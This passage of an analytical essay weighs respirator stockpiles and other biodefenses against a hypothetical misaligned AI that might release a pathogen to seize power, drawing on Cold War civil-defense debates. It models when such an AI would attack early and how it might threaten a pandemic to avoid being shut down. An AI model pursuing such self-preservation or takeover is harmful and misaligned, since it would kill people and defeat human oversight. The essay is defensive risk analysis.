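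### What the defenders replied

The Heritage Foundation thought it peculiar to expect the Soviet Union to attack before American civil defenses were ready. It argued that Soviet planners wanted to destroy American weapons and limit damage to their own country, and that killing civilians who might soon have shelters would do neither. It also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that civil defense "threatens no one."

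The reply about Soviet aims is persuasive, but the claim that civil defense threatens no one is not, at least as the Heritage Foundation defended it. The foundation conceded that civil defense threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate, which was what worried the critics. Dyson's remark fits respirators better, since most misaligned AIs would not rely on a threat of retaliation.

Defenders also thought an imbalance in defenses was more dangerous than defenses themselves. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, imagined a crisis in which the Soviet Union evacuated its cities in good order while Americans fled in chaos. He thought this would badly weaken the president's bargaining position. If both sides could protect similar shares of their people, neither would gain an advantage by evacuating. Matching a misaligned AI's defenses makes little sense, because pathogens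 can't infect an AI.

Turner told the August meeting that a better American program would only mildly affect Soviet perceptions. Some of his colleagues thought Soviet leaders cared only about American offensive weapons. The record can't settle the dispute, because neither country ever evacuated its cities in a crisis, and the Soviet program went on for decades without provoking an attack.

### When biological defense looks like preparation for biological war

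Governments have often had trouble telling each other's biological defenses from weapons programs. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows protective work, and it created no inspectors to check whether a program was protective. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Ken Alibek, who was second in command of the program's ostensibly civilian branch, later wrote that he had believed the United States was doing the same until he toured American sites in December 1991.

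Secrecy has made American biodefense work look more suspicious. In 2001 journalists revealed that US agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to understand the threat. Officials considered the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought the Biological Weapons Convention forbade it. A foreign government that learned of such a project by spying would have had little reason to assume it was defensive.

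Protecting one's own people from a disease can also look threatening, because an attacker who spreads the disease needs the same protection. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered smallpox vaccinations for about half a million military personnel, partly out of concern that Iraq might have the virus. Three months later, the United States invaded Iraq. An Iraqi officer who took the vaccinations as a sign of war would have been right, although the United States had no plan to use smallpox.

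Stockpiling respirators could also alarm a rival, though less than running a laboratory that studies possible weapons, because a stockpile produces no dangerous knowledge. A country whose whole population could filter its air would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen that might spread back across its borders, and a suspicious rival might respond with a weapons program of its own. Sharing the equipment abroad would reduce that suspicion. It would also protect more people from an AI, which has no reason to confine an attack to one country.

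### The four pillars

The best-known proposal for general biodefenses is Snyder-Beattie's "four pillars" plan. Respirators, protected buildings and early detection would keep society running while scientists developed a vaccine or treatment. He thinks everything except the medical work could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

| | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
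| Respirators | Most of the world's critical workers can get one within 24 hours | Less than $500 million for 30 million in the United States |
| Buildings | Ordinary people can make a building safe within two weeks, with at least a thousandfold reduction in exposure | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Detection | Experts recognize any new pathogen at least a month before it reaches most people | Less than $100 million a year |

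The respirators are reusable rubber or plastic masks that filter out at least 99 percent of particles. If two people wear masks that also filter the air they breathe out, particles must pass through two filters, and only about one in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the price could fall to $10 and that the masks last 20 years in storage, which would work out at 50 cents per person per year.

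He compared this with the roughly $10 billion a year the United States was spending on missile defense, and said a mask for every American would cost about a hundredth as much. Buying 340 million masks at $10 each would cost $3.4 billion, a third of one year's missile defense budget. His comparison is roughly right if the masks last 20 years, because the cost is then $170 million a year, or nearly 2 percent of that budget.

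The $500 million budget for essential workers also assumes masks cheaper than $50 each. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. Studies estimate that the United States would need to protect between 12 million and 45 million people to keep its infrastructure working. People can't eat or sleep in a respirator, so the plan also includes buildings. One of Snyder-Beattie's ideas is to fill rooms with propylene glycol vapor, which kills germs in the air and is already used in fog machines.

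A biodefense program that takes two years gives a misaligned AI less time to prepare an early attack than one that takes ten. But the faster program is also more likely to be finished while the AI is still in place, which may give the AI more reason to attack early.

### Deterrence by resilience

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) proposed a much broader program for the US government in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report published in August by Harvard's Belfer Center. They begin with the weaknesses of older kinds of deterrence. A government can't punish an attacker it can't identify, and a biological attack may be secret or look like a natural outbreak. The attacker may also be a small group with no territory to threaten. They also doubt that governments can reliably keep the tools out of attackers' hands, because biotechnology is spreading through ordinary research and business.

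Biodefenses would limit the harm an attack could do and help the country recover quickly, rather than intercept the attack as missile defenses aim to. Attackers would then lose confidence in gaining anything from it. This is still largely deterrence by denial, but it adds recovery. An attacker who hopes to cripple a country for years may be discouraged by evidence that it would be working again in weeks.

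Their recommendations include nationwide wastewater monitoring, with a dedicated fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. They also want a reserve of biotechnology companies for the government to call on in a crisis, modeled on the way airlines lend aircraft to the military. Finally, they recommend getting better at working out where an outbreak came from and whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate.

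Being able to trace an attack quickly could matter a great deal if an AI were behind it. Governments might otherwise blame each other and go to war while the AI carried on unnoticed, whereas if they knew the source, even a partly successful attack might unite them against the AI.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the attacker has the advantage in biology today, while Snyder-Beattie thinks the defender can eventually win. If both are right, an AI that relied on a pathogen would have good prospects now and poor ones later, the situation most likely to tempt it to hurry. The Belfer program could leave a long interval before the defender gains the advantage, because much of it requires new laws and institutions, whereas respirators need to be manufactured and stored.

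### Protecting the people who keep things running

Thirty million respirators would cover about 9 percent of Americans. A missile defense that stopped 9 percent of a large Soviet attack would have achieved almost nothing, since the remaining warheads could still have destroyed every major city. A missile defense had to stop nearly every warhead to be of much use in an all-out war.

An AI that plans to take over by killing people needs its attack to be complete, so even a partial defense could stop it. Suppose a pandemic made most Americans too ill or frightened to leave home, but the protected 9 percent kept the electricity, water and food supply going. Many of the people at home would survive as a result. The government could still send soldiers to data centers, and scientists could keep looking for a treatment. The AI would have caused a catastrophe and revealed itself without gaining control.

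Cold War planners partly recognized the value of protecting essential workers. The Soviet program gave them and the country's leaders priority over everyone else, and the congressional analysts thought that shelters for key workers in American cities could keep essential industries running during an evacuation (Atomic Archive). But protecting workers accomplishes more against a pathogen, which leaves machinery intact, than against a nuclear attack, which would also destroy the factories.

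How much a partial supply of masks reduces an AI's chances of a successful attack depends on who gets them. If the government handed out 30 million at random, only about one essential worker in eleven would have one, and the AI's chances would change little until the program was nearly complete. If essential workers came first, its chances could drop sharply after the first year's deliveries. The AI would then have less time to act before its opportunity closed, but an early attack would also be more likely to meet a defense that already works.

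Partial biodefense coverage can also help people who have no protection, whereas an interceptor over Chicago did not protect Denver. If each infected person would normally infect four others, the outbreak stops growing once three quarters of the population has complete protection, because each case then leads to only one more. Even half that coverage would slow the outbreak and give laboratories more time.

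None of these defenses works against every plan. An AI that used a pandemic to create confusion while it manipulated a government might not need to kill many people. The defenses could also fail if workers refused to leave their families or found that their masks didn't fit. Even a defense that saves the power stations could leave millions of people dead, so protecting essential workers is a reasonable first step but isn't enough.

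### Whether safer people would shut an AI down sooner

The Soviet fear of American missile defenses suggests an objection to building biodefenses. If people have less to fear from a pandemic, they may be quicker to shut an AI down, and an AI that expects this may attack first.

This can happen only if fear of a pandemic is keeping people from shutting the AI down. Either the AI must have openly threatened to start one, a possibility Wiblin raised with Snyder-Beattie, or its developers must suspect that it could.

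When an AI is holding the world's population hostage, a large part of the purpose of a biodefense is to make people freer to shut it down. The Cold War comparison misleads here because a Soviet government that lost its deterrent might have been attacked without having done anything, whereas this AI has already taken hostages. The AI may still attack when its threat weakens, so people would do better to complete their protection quickly than to announce it in stages.

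The opposite danger, overconfidence, seems more likely to merit attention in ordinary times. Some critics of civil defense feared that leaders who felt safe would become reckless. Similarly, AI developers who thought respirators had solved biological risk might spend less on safeguards, or release a model they would otherwise have held back. That would give misaligned AIs more opportunities, whether or not they feared being shut down.

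### Whether to forgo biodefenses

Brzezinski told the August 1978 meeting that SALT III, the next round of arms talks, should limit civil defense as SALT I had limited missile defense in 1972. The administration had already considered talks on civil defense, and Aaron had circulated a paper on how they might work (*US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group*, 1977). The Soviet Union wasn't interested, and Carter decided to strengthen the American program instead.

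About six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit missile defenses, their governments signed the convention that banned biological weapons but left defenses against them legal. The Soviet Union later violated the ban, which showed why it was sensible to keep the defenses. People can't count on a misaligned AI to honor a ban either.

Unlike missile interceptors, biodefenses also protect against natural threats, so forgoing them would leave people exposed to dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, that there are roughly even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that COVID-19 cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion through 2024. A $1 billion program would have paid for itself by preventing less than 0.01% of that loss.

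These benefits can be weighed against a rough estimate of the harm from hardening. In the two-period model, if the AI's chance of survival is equally likely to take any value, hardening does net harm only when a failed attempt is more than about two fifths as bad as a takeover. If a takeover would kill everyone and a failed attempt would kill half of humanity, which is above that threshold, hardening raises expected deaths from 47% to about 50% of the world's population, an increase of roughly 240 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI in this position will ever exist, the expected increase is about 24 million deaths.

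A 50 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people amounts to 10 million expected deaths. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1 to 3 percent in our lifetimes. If half a percentage point of that risk comes from human attackers and accidents, it adds 40 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Biodefenses that prevented half of all these deaths would save 25 million lives in expectation.

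The benefits and harms of hardening are almost equal in this example only because it assumes that a failed attempt would kill 4 billion people. If a failed attempt killed 30 percent of humanity, hardening would also reduce the expected deaths from AI, so no harm would offset its other benefits. Several of these numbers are invented, and someone who put the chance of such an AI at 50 percent would reach a more pessimistic conclusion in the 4 billion case.

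Forgoing biodefenses could still be the safer choice if several conditions held. The AI would need to have a real chance of success already, but be holding back mainly because it expected better odds later. A failed attempt would have to be nearly as terrible as a successful one, perhaps because it came years before the respirators were delivered. People would also have to use the extra time to find or replace the AI before it grew stronger. Otherwise, they would face a more capable attacker with no better protection.

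The AI would also have to believe that people had really given up on biodefenses. A government that cancels a respirator program can revive it a year later, and the next serious outbreak would create enormous pressure to do so. An AI that understood this would still expect to lose its opportunity, but it would be less able to predict when. People who wanted to reassure a hidden AI would have to remain defenseless through every ordinary epidemic, without ever knowing whether the AI existed.
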